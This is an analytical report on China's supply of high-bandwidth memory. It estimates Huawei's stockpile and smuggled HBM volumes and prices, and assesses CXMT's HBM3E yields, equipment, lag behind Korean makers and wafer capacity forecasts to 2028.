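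Estimates of how much memory is left may depend on how they treat 2024. SemiAnalysis's 13 million is the number of stacks China had procured, some of which may have gone into accelerators well before the deadline. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Epoch AI deducts only production from late 2024 onwards. If the 13 million includes the memory for everything Huawei shipped in 2024, much less was left at the end of 2025.

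SemiAnalysis's shipment figures add up to about 659,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs over the two years, if all of the 2024 units were 910Bs. With four stacks per 910B, eight per 910C and an 80% packaging yield, those accelerators would have used about 9.8 million stacks. Huawei's 80% share of the stockpile was 10.4 million stacks, so it would have had about 600,000 left, enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. That would mean the stockpile was nearly gone by the end of 2025, as SemiAnalysis predicted. Epoch AI's higher figure is right only if most of the 13 million stacks were still unused in late 2024. The 7 million that Samsung reportedly shipped in the final month were clearly unused then, but the other 6 million could have arrived at any time before that.

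News reports from late 2026 show that memory was scarce, but not when the old stock ran out. Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to sources in a September Reuters story summarised in *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) covered a report that Huawei had told some clients to find their own HBM. Later that month, Downing wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese producer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping.

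By December 2026 Huawei's stockpile was probably either gone or too small to affect its output much. Huawei would have had less reason to send its customers looking for HBM if it had a large reserve of any usable kind. It could still have had some old Samsung stacks while being short of newer ones for the 950DT.

### Stocks held by other companies

If Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, other Chinese companies received 2.6 million. At an 80% packaging yield, that would be enough for 260,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, or 520,000 with four.

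Reuters' sources named three buyers of HBM, which were Baidu, which designs its own accelerators, the internet company Tencent, and the chip design startup Haawking. They said satellite manufacturers were also buying it, but gave no quantities and described the total volume as hard to estimate. Some buyers may have passed their HBM on to other companies, since Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's customers supplied Huawei.

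Reuters' sources said in September 2026 that Cambricon had raised the indicated price of its next accelerator, tentatively called the 690, by 20% to 30% in two months, and that the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases. These increases suggest that all three have to buy memory at current prices, at least for new products. They don't prove that the companies' stocks are empty, since a company with cheap memory in storage can also charge more when its competitors do.

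Any stacks these companies kept reduce what Huawei had. For every additional million that stayed elsewhere, Huawei could make 100,000 fewer 910Cs.

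## How much restricted memory still reaches China, and what does it cost?

Foreign HBM was still reaching China in late 2026, according to several reports, but nobody has published a reliable count. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory was enough for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026, and calls its estimate highly speculative. Both figures assume a price of $15 per gigabyte. In November 2026 a broker in Shenzhen quoted about $4,000 for one HBM3E stack, or more than $100 per gigabyte.

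### The allegations against CoAsia and Faraday

The best-known allegation comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025), which named the companies behind the Taiwanese decoy packages. It alleged that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that helps other firms design chips, and that Faraday had the memory packaged with cheap processors and shipped it to China. As evidence, it cited a jump in CoAsia's revenue soon after the US controls took effect.

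Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that recovering HBM by desoldering was impossible. People in the trade have since described Chinese workshops that recover HBM this way, though the workshops ruin many of the stacks.

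CoAsia's accounts fit the timing of the allegation. Its revenue was 28.2 billion Taiwan dollars in 2024 and 35.4 billion in the twelve months to March 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Income Statement* (2025). The two periods differ only in their first quarters, so CoAsia took in about 7.2 billion more, or roughly $220 million, in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Revenue* (2026) gives 34.7 billion for all of 2025, so sales from April to December were slightly lower than in the same months of 2024.

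In September 2025 Patel and colleagues said they believed this trade had ended because they had exposed it, first privately in January and later in public. They also said HBM might still be arriving from other sources. CoAsia's accounts are consistent with their view, but don't show what the company sold or where it ended up. Some of the jump may have been ordinary growth, since revenue had already risen by 26% in 2024.

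TrendForce reported that Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its export control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply either of them. The government cited national security and non-proliferation. The listing makes direct sales to Huawei harder, but a company that sells to an intermediary may not know, or may not ask, who the final buyer is.

### Reports from 2026

In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) wrote in June that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3 from the big memory producers. Their industry contacts described re-exports through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries, and partly assembled products from which buyers could recover the memory. They gave no quantities. The US licence requirement also applies to those foreign offices.

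The most detailed account is The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, from November 2026. It describes the same basic method as the 2025 allegations, now applied to HBM3E. Stan (2026), in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*, lists the sources as smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. Samsung and SK Hynix replied that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both replies could be true even if the report is accurate, because a producer can sell HBM to a chip design firm without knowing that the firm's processors are decoys.

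TechRadar pointed out that The Information's report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The report is therefore good evidence that a trade exists, but it can't support a reliable estimate of the trade's size. The Information itself said the full extent was unclear.

According to the same report, Huawei told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find that memory themselves. Huawei had previously announced that the 960 would use Huawei's own HBM. Eight foreign 12-high HBM3E stacks would provide 288 GB and about 9.6 TB/s, matching the 960's published capacity and the higher of its two published bandwidths. At the broker's price, those eight stacks would cost $32,000 per accelerator.

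Huawei's request suggests that the company can't get enough suitable HBM from CXMT and its own suppliers combined. The request also passes the cost and some of the legal risk to the customers. If the practice spreads, smuggled HBM will become harder to count, because internet companies will buy stacks that end up in Huawei's accelerators.

### How Epoch AI estimates the volume

CoAsia and Faraday publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI treats whatever exceeds their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by $15 to get gigabytes, and assumes that Huawei receives 80%. It assigns the 2025 memory to the 910C and the 2026 memory to the 950DT. If 80% of packages work in both cases, its results imply these totals:

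- 2025: 150,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.8 = 24 million GB for Huawei and 30 million GB for all buyers, worth $450 million;
- 2026: 80,000 × 96 GB ÷ 0.8 = 9.6 million GB for Huawei and 12 million GB for all buyers, worth $180 million.

CoAsia's jump in revenue in early 2025 accounts for about half of the first sum and would pay for the memory in about 73,000 910Cs. Faraday's extra revenue might account for the rest, but in the alleged scheme the memory went from CoAsia to Faraday, so the same stacks would appear in both companies' revenue. If Epoch AI added the two together, it counted some memory twice.

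The method is less reliable for 2026 because higher prices can now raise a distributor's revenue even if it sells no more memory. A revenue increase that would have looked suspicious in early 2025 was normal a year later. Supreme Electronics, another memory distributor, doubled its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 as prices soared (Liu, *Supreme's 1Q26 server revenue surpasses mobile as CSP demand boosts memory prices*). Worldwide, the value of memory exports reached a record in April, while the volume was about the same as a year earlier (SemiAnalysis, *ChipBook May '26 Edition*, 2026).

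Epoch AI's estimate could also be too low, even if none of CoAsia's or Faraday's extra revenue in 2026 came from smuggling. Its method detects only memory that passes through those two companies, and the 2026 reports describe other routes.

### Is $15 per gigabyte realistic?

At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, an 8-high, 24 GB stack costs $360 and a 12-high, 36 GB stack costs $540. The Shenzhen broker said an HBM3E unit sold in China for several hundred dollars in late 2025, so Epoch AI's price is reasonable for that year. By November 2026 the broker's price was about $4,000, or $167 per gigabyte for the 24 GB stack and $111 for the 36 GB stack.

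The table shows how many 950DTs the implied $180 million would support at different prices, with Huawei's share and the packaging yield held at 80% and four stacks per accelerator.

| Price per stack | Stacks bought | 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| $360 (Epoch AI's price for 24 GB) | 500,000 | 80,000 |
| $1,000 | 180,000 | about 29,000 |
| $2,000 | 90,000 | about 14,000 |
| $4,000 (the broker's price) | 45,000 | about 7,000 |

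The bottom row is probably too low, because a distributor makes the first sale in the chain and charges less than the street price. A Shenzhen broker's price also covers the decoy processor, packaging, transport, removal and every middleman's profit. It must cover broken stacks too. If half of all stacks fail, the cost per usable stack doubles. A broker's quote for a few stacks during a shortage may also be well above what a large buyer pays.

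CoAsia's accounts give an idea of how much the two prices can differ. Its gross profit was under 3% of revenue in 2024. On the additional sales of early 2025 it was about 7%, higher than usual but far below a black-market markup. If those sales were HBM, someone further down the supply chain made most of the money.

Even so, $15 looks too low for 2026. People in the industry told Reuters that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If "several" means four, a stack that sells for $4,000 on the grey market would cost an ordinary customer about $1,000, and Epoch AI's method would give about 29,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. Prices were lower earlier in the year, so the best figure for the whole of 2026 may lie between the two, if the extra revenue came from HBM.

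Epoch AI elsewhere calls $15 per gigabyte "very conservative" when it estimates what an enormous smuggling operation would cost in 2028. A low price is conservative there because it understates the cost, but it overstates the amount of memory when the calculation starts from a sum of money.

High prices don't rule out a large flow of restricted memory to China. To make 80,000 950DTs, Huawei would need 400,000 stacks, which would cost $1.6 billion at the broker's price, or $20,000 per working accelerator. Customers have recently been willing to cover that amount.

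### What accelerator prices show

Chinese accelerators became much more expensive during 2026. The prices in the table come from Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), which cites three people familiar with the matter. Huawei and the other chipmakers did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

| Product | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Increase |
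|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | about 167,000–208,000 yuan in July, calculated from the increase | above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20–50% |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | above 80,000 yuan | about 30% |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | above 110,000 yuan | about 22% |
| Cambricon 690 | no figure | no figure | 20–30% since July |

MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by similar amounts. The 950DT's new price is almost double the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed when there was no official price.

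Four stacks at $4,000 each would cost $16,000, or 43% of the 950DT's price. The share rises to 54% after allowing for packages that fail. At $360 a stack, the memory would have cost $1,440, or about 4%. These shares apply only to a card built entirely with black-market memory. Huawei has not disclosed who makes the 950DT's HBM, and CXMT may charge much less than a smuggler.

Higher memory prices could explain the whole increase in the 950DT's price. The card's price rose by between about $6,200 and $12,400 in two months, or $1,550 to $3,100 for each of its four memory stacks. The broker's price for a stack rose by more than $3,000 over a year.

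But HBM is one of several things in short supply. The price of the 950PR rose by about 30%, more than the price of the 910C, even though the 950PR probably contains no HBM and the 910C has eight stacks. Ordinary memory has also become more expensive, and Chinese companies are competing for whatever computing power they can get. ByteDance is taking 100,000 processors from Iluvatar CoreX this year, twice as many as before, and Iluvatar has given up some it had reserved for itself. The price increases are strong evidence that accelerators and memory are scarce in general, but weaker evidence of a shortage of HBM in particular. The broker's price is more direct evidence of an HBM shortage, although it comes from one person.

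### Smuggling during a worldwide shortage

In 2024 Samsung had millions of HBM2E stacks to sell and few customers for them outside China. Smugglers in late 2026 want HBM3E, which accelerator makers outside China also want, during a general memory shortage. Wang and colleagues expected DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by a low-to-mid-teens percentage in 2027.

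This makes diversion harder. A producer that can sell every stack legally gains little by risking a breach of US rules, and Wang and colleagues expect all three producers to be less willing to do so. An unknown design firm has to compete with established customers for memory, and a large order of scarce memory for a weak processor is more likely to attract attention. Each stack that breaks also costs the smuggler more.

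The DRAM shortage also makes each successful delivery more profitable, and Wang and colleagues think it could last through 2028. According to them, Chinese accelerator designers still prefer foreign HBM3 or HBM3E to CXMT's product when they can get it, so demand for foreign memory is unlikely to fade soon.

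## How far has CXMT got in making high-bandwidth memory?

CXMT was probably making HBM3E by the end of 2026, but at least 60% of its output was failing. Morgan Stanley said on 5 December that volume production had begun in November at a yield of about 40%, according to *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026). Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had estimated the yield at about 25%. Samsung and SK Hynix, which began making HBM3E in volume in 2024, now get yields of about 70%.

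CXMT itself discloses very little. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

### From wafer to finished stack

CXMT builds memory circuits on a silicon wafer in several hundred steps, printing each layer's pattern with light, etching it and depositing new material. A stray particle or a misaligned layer can ruin a die. HBM dies fail more often than commodity ones because they are larger and, as Wang and colleagues point out, have to perform better.

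The factory makes the TSVs before it finishes the wiring. An etcher cuts thousands of narrow holes, typically around 50 micrometres deep, into each die. Other machines coat the walls of the holes with an insulating film and fill them with copper. A gap in the film lets current leak into the silicon, and a bubble in the copper can break the connection. Copper also expands more than silicon when it gets hot, which can crack the silicon around a TSV.

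A tester then touches each die with fine probes and checks its memory cells. The factory can switch in spare cells to repair small faults, but it has to discard dies with larger ones. The share of dies that pass is the die yield. If 35% of dies worked and CXMT stacked them in eights without this test, only about one stack in 4,400 would contain no bad die.

Next, the factory glues the wafer face down to a stiff carrier and grinds the back until less than a tenth of the wafer's thickness remains. It etches the new surface to expose the ends of the TSVs, adds tiny solder bumps and cuts the wafer into dies. Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily, and any damage at this stage destroys dies that have already passed testing.

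The DRAM dies are stacked on a base die. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had passed its base-die technology to contract chipmakers, including Nexchip, which the city of Hefei backs. A base die is simpler to make than the DRAM above it, but a defective one still ruins the stack.

Memory makers join the dies in one of two ways. SK Hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF), which melts the solder between all the dies in one heating step and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), which presses and heats the dies onto the stack one at a time, with a thin film between each pair.

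MR-MUF is faster than TC-NCF, and its resin carries heat out of the stack better. But little holds the dies flat while the solder melts, so thin ones can warp. TC-NCF keeps the dies flat by pressing on them, but each die needs a separate bonding cycle, and film or air trapped between two bumps can block the connection. Wang and colleagues say it is still debatable which method CXMT uses. They think CXMT's stacking has gradually improved through its work with Tongfu Microelectronics, a leading Chinese packaging company.

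Finally, CXMT tests the finished stack at full speed and high temperature. Some stacks work but run too slowly or too hot. Whether they count as failures depends on the speed CXMT has promised its customers, so a manufacturer can raise its yield by promising a lower speed.

### Where CXMT gets its tools

CXMT mostly depends on foreign machines. The table combines the legal position described earlier with reports of what CXMT can get in practice.

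| Step | Foreign tools | Chinese tools |
|---|---|---|
| Printing DRAM circuits | Older Dutch and Japanese immersion lithography machines | No advanced machines likely until after 2030, according to Epoch AI |
| Etching and lining TSVs | US machines need a licence; leading Japanese ones were still on sale to CXMT in September 2025 | Naura offers etching, deposition and cleaning machines |
| Cutting and aligning dies | Still outside the US controls in February 2026 | Unclear |
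| Bonding | Hanmi's advanced machines are restricted; older ones are slower but usable | Maxwell has developed hybrid bonders |
| Testing | CXMT received US and Japanese testers before the controls | Unclear |

CXMT had already received American and Japanese equipment suitable for producing and testing HBM before the December 2024 rule, according to Sumability's *Chinese Chipmaker Races to Develop Domestic High-Bandwidth Memory Chips for AI*, a summary of press reports. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT has enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. This suggests that access to equipment will limit CXMT's expansion more than it limits the company's first production lines.

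Naura is the most important Chinese alternative. It has about 30% of China's market for etching tools and has adapted machines for several steps in making HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. But in January 2026 it was unclear whether CXMT or anyone else had qualified those machines for mass production. A third company, U-Precision, offers HBM packaging equipment, though the details are vague. Tom's Hardware warned that new local tools could slow the improvement in yields, especially if manufacturers lacked good inspection equipment. Without it, engineers have to find the source of a defect by trial and error.

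China is stronger in hybrid bonding, which uses no solder. YMTC, the flash memory maker that controls XMC, already bonds whole wafers this way. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware covered a reported partnership between YMTC and CXMT. XMC had earlier bought hybrid bonding equipment to process about 3,000 HBM wafers a month.

These skills will help little with HBM3E, which doesn't need hybrid bonding. The industry had expected to introduce it with HBM5, but *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that it may come even later because the process is expensive and hard to control. SemiAnalysis reported from a technical conference that SK Hynix had compared hybrid bonding with both solder-based methods for HBM4.

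In November 2025 ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argued that a lack of advanced equipment would keep holding China back, and that reaching HBM3E would be a tremendous achievement. Within a year CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E despite the shortage of tools, though the shortage may help explain why so many of the stacks fail. Wang and colleagues suspect that limited equipment and manufacturing experience are still holding CXMT back.

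### How the losses multiply

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues modelled CXMT's 8-high HBM3 with a die yield of 35% and a stacking yield of 70%. The overall stack yield is the product of the two:

0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25%

The die yield looks low beside that of CXMT's commodity memory. DIGITIMES cited Chinese reports that more than 80% of CXMT's DDR5 dies worked. HBM dies are larger, which could account for much of the gap. Tom's Hardware puts HBM3 dies at three or four times the size of commodity ones. If defects fall at random, that would reduce an 80% yield to 51% (0.8³) or 41% (0.8⁴). The remaining losses could come from the TSVs and from dies that work but are too slow for HBM.

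Taller stacks have lower yields because each added die is another chance to fail. A 70% stacking yield for eight dies means each die is added successfully about 95.6% of the time. At the same rate, 58.6% of 12-die stacks would work. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dies in both processes.

| | 8-high | 12-high |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that pass the wafer test | 350 | 350 |
| Stacks begun | about 44 | about 29 |
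| Stacking yield | 70% | 59% |
| Working stacks | about 31 | about 17 |
| Share of the original 1,000 dies in working stacks | 24.5% | 20.5% |

The real result for 12-high stacks would probably be worse. The industry standard limits a stack's total height, so the dies in a 12-high stack have to be thinner. SK Hynix made them 40% thinner for its first 12-high HBM3E. Thinner dies warp and crack more easily, and heat from the lower dies has to pass through more layers. Even the leading producers have trouble with cracking and heat in 12-high HBM4, according to Wang and colleagues.

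The paper's figures suggest that die yield limits CXMT's HBM production more than stacking does, although the paper calls stacking the main obstacle. In its model, CXMT loses 65% of its dies before stacking and 30% of its stacks afterwards, for an overall yield of about 25%. Raising the die yield by 15 percentage points would lift the overall yield to 35%, while the same improvement in stacking yield would lift it only to 30%. Stacking may still become the larger problem when CXMT moves to 12-high products.

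Low yields also make each working stack expensive. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many dies per working stack as SK Hynix does at 70%. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's cost per bit is more than 30% above its competitors' even for ordinary DDR5, which is much easier to make.

### Do the published yields measure the same thing?

Four estimates appeared in the second half of 2026, or just before it. They cover two products and probably different stages of production.

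| Origin | Date | Product | Yield | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | June | 8-high HBM3 | about 25% | Dies and stacking, from a model |
| Two Reuters sources | 28 October | HBM3E | 20–30% | Output that meets specifications |
| Nomura | 3 December | CXMT's HBM | about 25% | Output after final test |
| Morgan Stanley | 5 December | HBM3E | about 40% | Stage not specified |

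*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) attributes the Reuters figure to two people familiar with the matter, who compared CXMT's yield of 20% to 30% with about 70% at SK Hynix. That comparison suggests they meant finished stacks. Wang and colleagues put the yield of a mature DRAM process of CXMT's current generation at 85% to 90% before stacking, so 70% would be low for SK Hynix's dies alone but reasonable after stacking losses. If the sources meant only dies, CXMT's overall yield would be 14% to 21%, assuming 70% of stacks succeed.

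The Reuters and SemiAnalysis figures therefore probably measure the same thing, but for different generations. HBM3E should be harder to make than HBM3, so if the yields are similar, CXMT had either improved since June or was accepting slower stacks. One of the Reuters sources said the HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing. If CXMT's stacks had to match the speed of SK Hynix's HBM3E, its yield could be lower than any of these estimates.

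DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* reported a final yield of 25% for 8-high HBM3 in September. This is so close to the June model's figure that it may be the same estimate, repeated secondhand.

Morgan Stanley's 40% is harder to reconcile with the others. Nomura's lower figure is only two days older, which leaves little time for CXMT to have improved. Morgan Stanley's figure may leave out the final test. In that case, 25 of every 40 stacks that reach the test would pass it.

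Epoch AI allows five months between starting a DRAM wafer and finishing an accelerator. Wafers that CXMT started in November could hardly have become tested stacks by 5 December, so the 40% figure must describe earlier batches or only part of the process. For output in 2026, 25% is the safer assumption, though 40% may be reasonable for early 2027.

CXMT is reportedly aiming for a yield of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. It would reach 50% if, for example, 65% of dies and 77% of stacks worked. South Korea's experience gives some reason to think the target is possible. Samsung and SK Hynix began HBM3E production with yields of only 10% to 20%, according to a Chinese report that 장 (2026) cites in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. But neither company publishes its yields, and both had already made several earlier generations in volume, which CXMT has not.

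### What CXMT planned and what happened

A chipmaker first sends samples for customers to test. It may then start trial output, often called risk production, before it has finished qualifying the product. Volume production comes later, though no fixed quantity defines it. News reports on CXMT often use "production" for any of these stages, so its progress looks faster in some reports than in others.

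| Product or plant | Earlier target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | Low-volume production by mid-2025 | In production by February 2026, though the starting date is unclear |
| HBM3 | Volume production in 2026, at first in the first half | Samples to Huawei by October 2025; still no stable supply in June 2026 |
| HBM3E | 2027 | Small quantities by August 2026; volume production reported from November |
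| Shanghai stacking plant | End of 2025, later mid-2026 | Expected at the end of 2026 |

Customers were already testing CXMT's HBM2 when TrendForce reported that low-volume production should begin by mid-2025. DIGITIMES wrote that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners by October 2025. CXMT planned volume production of HBM3 for 2026 and expected to finish developing HBM3E in 2027. Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* gives the same years for both products.

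The HBM3 plan then slipped. CXMT had intended to launch the memory in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In June Wang and colleagues wrote that it was still struggling to stabilise its supply of 8-high HBM3 and having more trouble with 12-high. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on 8-high and 12-high HBM3E. Customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027, when most mainstream accelerators would carry HBM3E or newer.

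At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. The company planned to expand in 2027, according to OODA Loop's summary of the report, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this output as risk production. On 28 October, one of the Reuters sources expected limited production within two months, which is consistent with Morgan Stanley's November date.

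It is less consistent with the late-November view, which Downing reported, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Both accounts could be right if CXMT had started its production line but shipped few stacks. The delay to CXMT's Shanghai plant also suggests that output is low. CXMT is spending 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion) on the plant, which will stack and package HBM, and its opening has slipped by about a year from the date that DIGITIMES gave. Until it opens, CXMT has to stack its dies elsewhere or rely on partners such as Tongfu.

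Going by the product names, CXMT missed its date for HBM3 and beat its date for HBM3E. In September 2025, Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* had reported, citing SemiAnalysis, that the earlier HBM3E date was possible. But if the new memory performs like HBM3, CXMT has in effect delivered the HBM3 it promised for early 2026, several months late and labelled as HBM3E.

### Which companies are testing it

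Huawei received the HBM3 samples. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head have been testing HBM3E with their own processors, and Tom's Hardware wrote that they could use it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests went well. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei, Cambricon and a few start-ups to adopt CXMT's HBM. They also report that Alibaba owns nearly 4% of CXMT, which gives it a financial reason to want the company to succeed.

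CXMT has sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, a standard design and an update meant to improve yields. One of the Reuters sources expected the memory to cost more than comparable foreign products. The higher price is less likely than normal to put buyers off, because Chinese designers now pay several times the usual price on the grey market.

Speed may be a bigger problem for Huawei than price. The Ascend 950DT needs 1 TB/s from each stack, so stacks that only matched standard HBM3 would be too slow. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to get round this with a custom, non-standard interface. A wider interface could move the same amount of data over slower connections, but it would require a different base die, and other accelerator designers could not easily use the stacks.

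Other Chinese companies are working on memory in this speed range. At the Semicon China trade fair in 2026, the packaging company JCET showed a design for HBM3E with 960 GB/s per stack, which is close to what the 950DT needs. Wccftech notes that JCET lacks the capacity to manufacture the memory itself.

Testing a chip does not commit a company to buying it, and Huawei reportedly still plans to use mostly Korean memory in the Ascend 960DT.

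### DRAM generations and the limits of older lithography

CXMT names its manufacturing processes G1, G2 and so on. Its competitors call their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, each with smaller circuits than the last. G4, at about 16 nanometres, corresponds to 1z, and DIGITIMES reported that the 2025 HBM3 samples used a 16-nanometre process. In early 2025, TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* identified the first G4 chips on the market, in a DDR5 module from the Chinese brand Gloway. Wang and colleagues expected G4 to account for most of CXMT's output in 2026. The next process, G5, corresponds to 1a.

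CXMT licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and recruited engineers from Qimonda and from American, Korean and Taiwanese companies. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Wang and colleagues think the engineers now matter more than the patents. This is especially likely for HBM, because Qimonda went bankrupt four years before SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip.

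Samsung and SK Hynix print the finest layers of their newer DRAM with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China. CXMT's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light, so it must expose the finest layers several times.

This does not rule out HBM3E. Wang and colleagues note that Micron made its 1a generation without EUV, and CXMT could in theory do the same with G5. Micron also made 1b without EUV and used it for both HBM3E and HBM4, before adopting EUV for the next generation. This suggests that CXMT could eventually make memory as advanced as HBM4 with older lithography. But Micron could buy the best etching, deposition and inspection machines from any supplier, and had decades of experience with its own processes. Wang and colleagues expect G5 to bring more design and fabrication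 problems, lower yields and a slower increase in production, particularly for HBM dies.

If CXMT makes its current HBM3E on G4, that could explain why it performs like HBM3. SK Hynix used 1z dies for HBM3 and moved to 1b for HBM3E. Older circuits use more power at a given speed, which heats the stack and forces it to run more slowly. If this explanation is right, CXMT would need to get G5 working well to match Korean HBM3E, and better stacking alone would not be enough.

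Huawei's roadmap requires much faster memory by late 2028. The Ascend 970 is supposed to have 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or 1.8 TB/s per stack if it uses eight stacks, which is well above HBM3E and a little below standard HBM4. Epoch AI infers from the roadmap that Huawei expects its suppliers to reach this level in time, but Huawei could instead be counting on a custom design or foreign memory.

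### How far behind the Korean makers is CXMT?

Published estimates of CXMT's lag in HBM range from about two to four years. In 2025, DIGITIMES and Wang put the lag at three to four years, while TechInsights put CXMT three years behind in ordinary DRAM. The Chinese report that 장 cites gave a lag of about two years for HBM3E in December 2026. Popa puts CXMT at least one generation behind, and Epoch AI puts it two generations behind.

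Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3E in March 2024, about two years and eight months before CXMT's reported start. If CXMT's product is equivalent to HBM3 instead, the lag is more than four years, because SK Hynix began mass-producing that generation in June 2022. CXMT is much further behind in quantity, which neither comparison takes into account.

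The leading Korean companies have also advanced and now sell HBM4. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race with SK Hynix* that the yield of Samsung's next version, HBM4E, had passed 70% in internal reliability tests by July 2026. In November, 고 (2026) concluded in *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* that CXMT was advancing in next-generation DRAM but not closing the gap in HBM, where low yields were raising its costs.

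CXMT has nevertheless quickly shortened the time by which it trails Korean producers. Its HBM2 came about nine years after the Korean version, and its HBM3E less than three. It saved much of that time by skipping intermediate generations, but it cannot do so between HBM3E and HBM4, because HBM4 is the next generation.

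## How many wafers will Chinese memory makers give to high-bandwidth memory by 2030?

In June, Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT may be starting about 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, less than a tenth of its capacity. They expect 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Estimates for 2030 run as high as 300,000, but they extend the same trend for two more years and assume that CXMT will add capacity about three times as fast as it does now. No other Chinese company has shown that it can make HBM in quantity.

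### Total capacity and the part used for HBM

Most published figures for CXMT's capacity cover all of its DRAM, nearly all of which goes into phones, computers and servers. These figures are easy to mistake for HBM capacity. For example, a heading in Zafar's *China Closes HBM Gap With Korea To Just Three Years* put CXMT's HBM capacity at 300,000 wafers a month, which was roughly the company's total capacity for all its products.

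The table shows the June forecast by Wang and colleagues, in wafer starts per month at the end of each year.

| End of year | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share | Left for commodity DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 260,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 320,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 365,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 400,000 |

On this path, CXMT's commodity memory capacity would still grow every year, but HBM would take a rising share of the capacity CXMT adds, from 29% in 2026 to 56% in 2028.

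Multiplying the year-end monthly rates by 12 overstates how many wafers CXMT starts during the year. If HBM starts rose steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 a month during 2026, CXMT would start about 210,000 wafers for HBM that year, compared with 360,000 if it ran at the December rate all year.

Wang and colleagues checked the 2025 figure against CXMT's filings. For later years, they assume that CXMT's technology improves and that the government pushes it towards HBM. Even the forecast for the end of 2026 may be too high, since CXMT reportedly began volume production of HBM3E only in November and its Shanghai stacking plant is a year late.

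Estimates of total capacity also differ. In February 2026 the market researcher Omdia put CXMT's output at 240,000 wafers a month and expected it to stay there all year because equipment was limited, according to a Chosun Biz report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. By June, Counterpoint Research put capacity at 320,000, so Omdia had either underestimated the expansion or counted differently. Nomura and others expect about 550,000 at the end of 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026). That is only 10% more than Wang and colleagues forecast, but the share that goes to HBM is much less certain.

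### The claim that CXMT would give HBM 20% of its wafers

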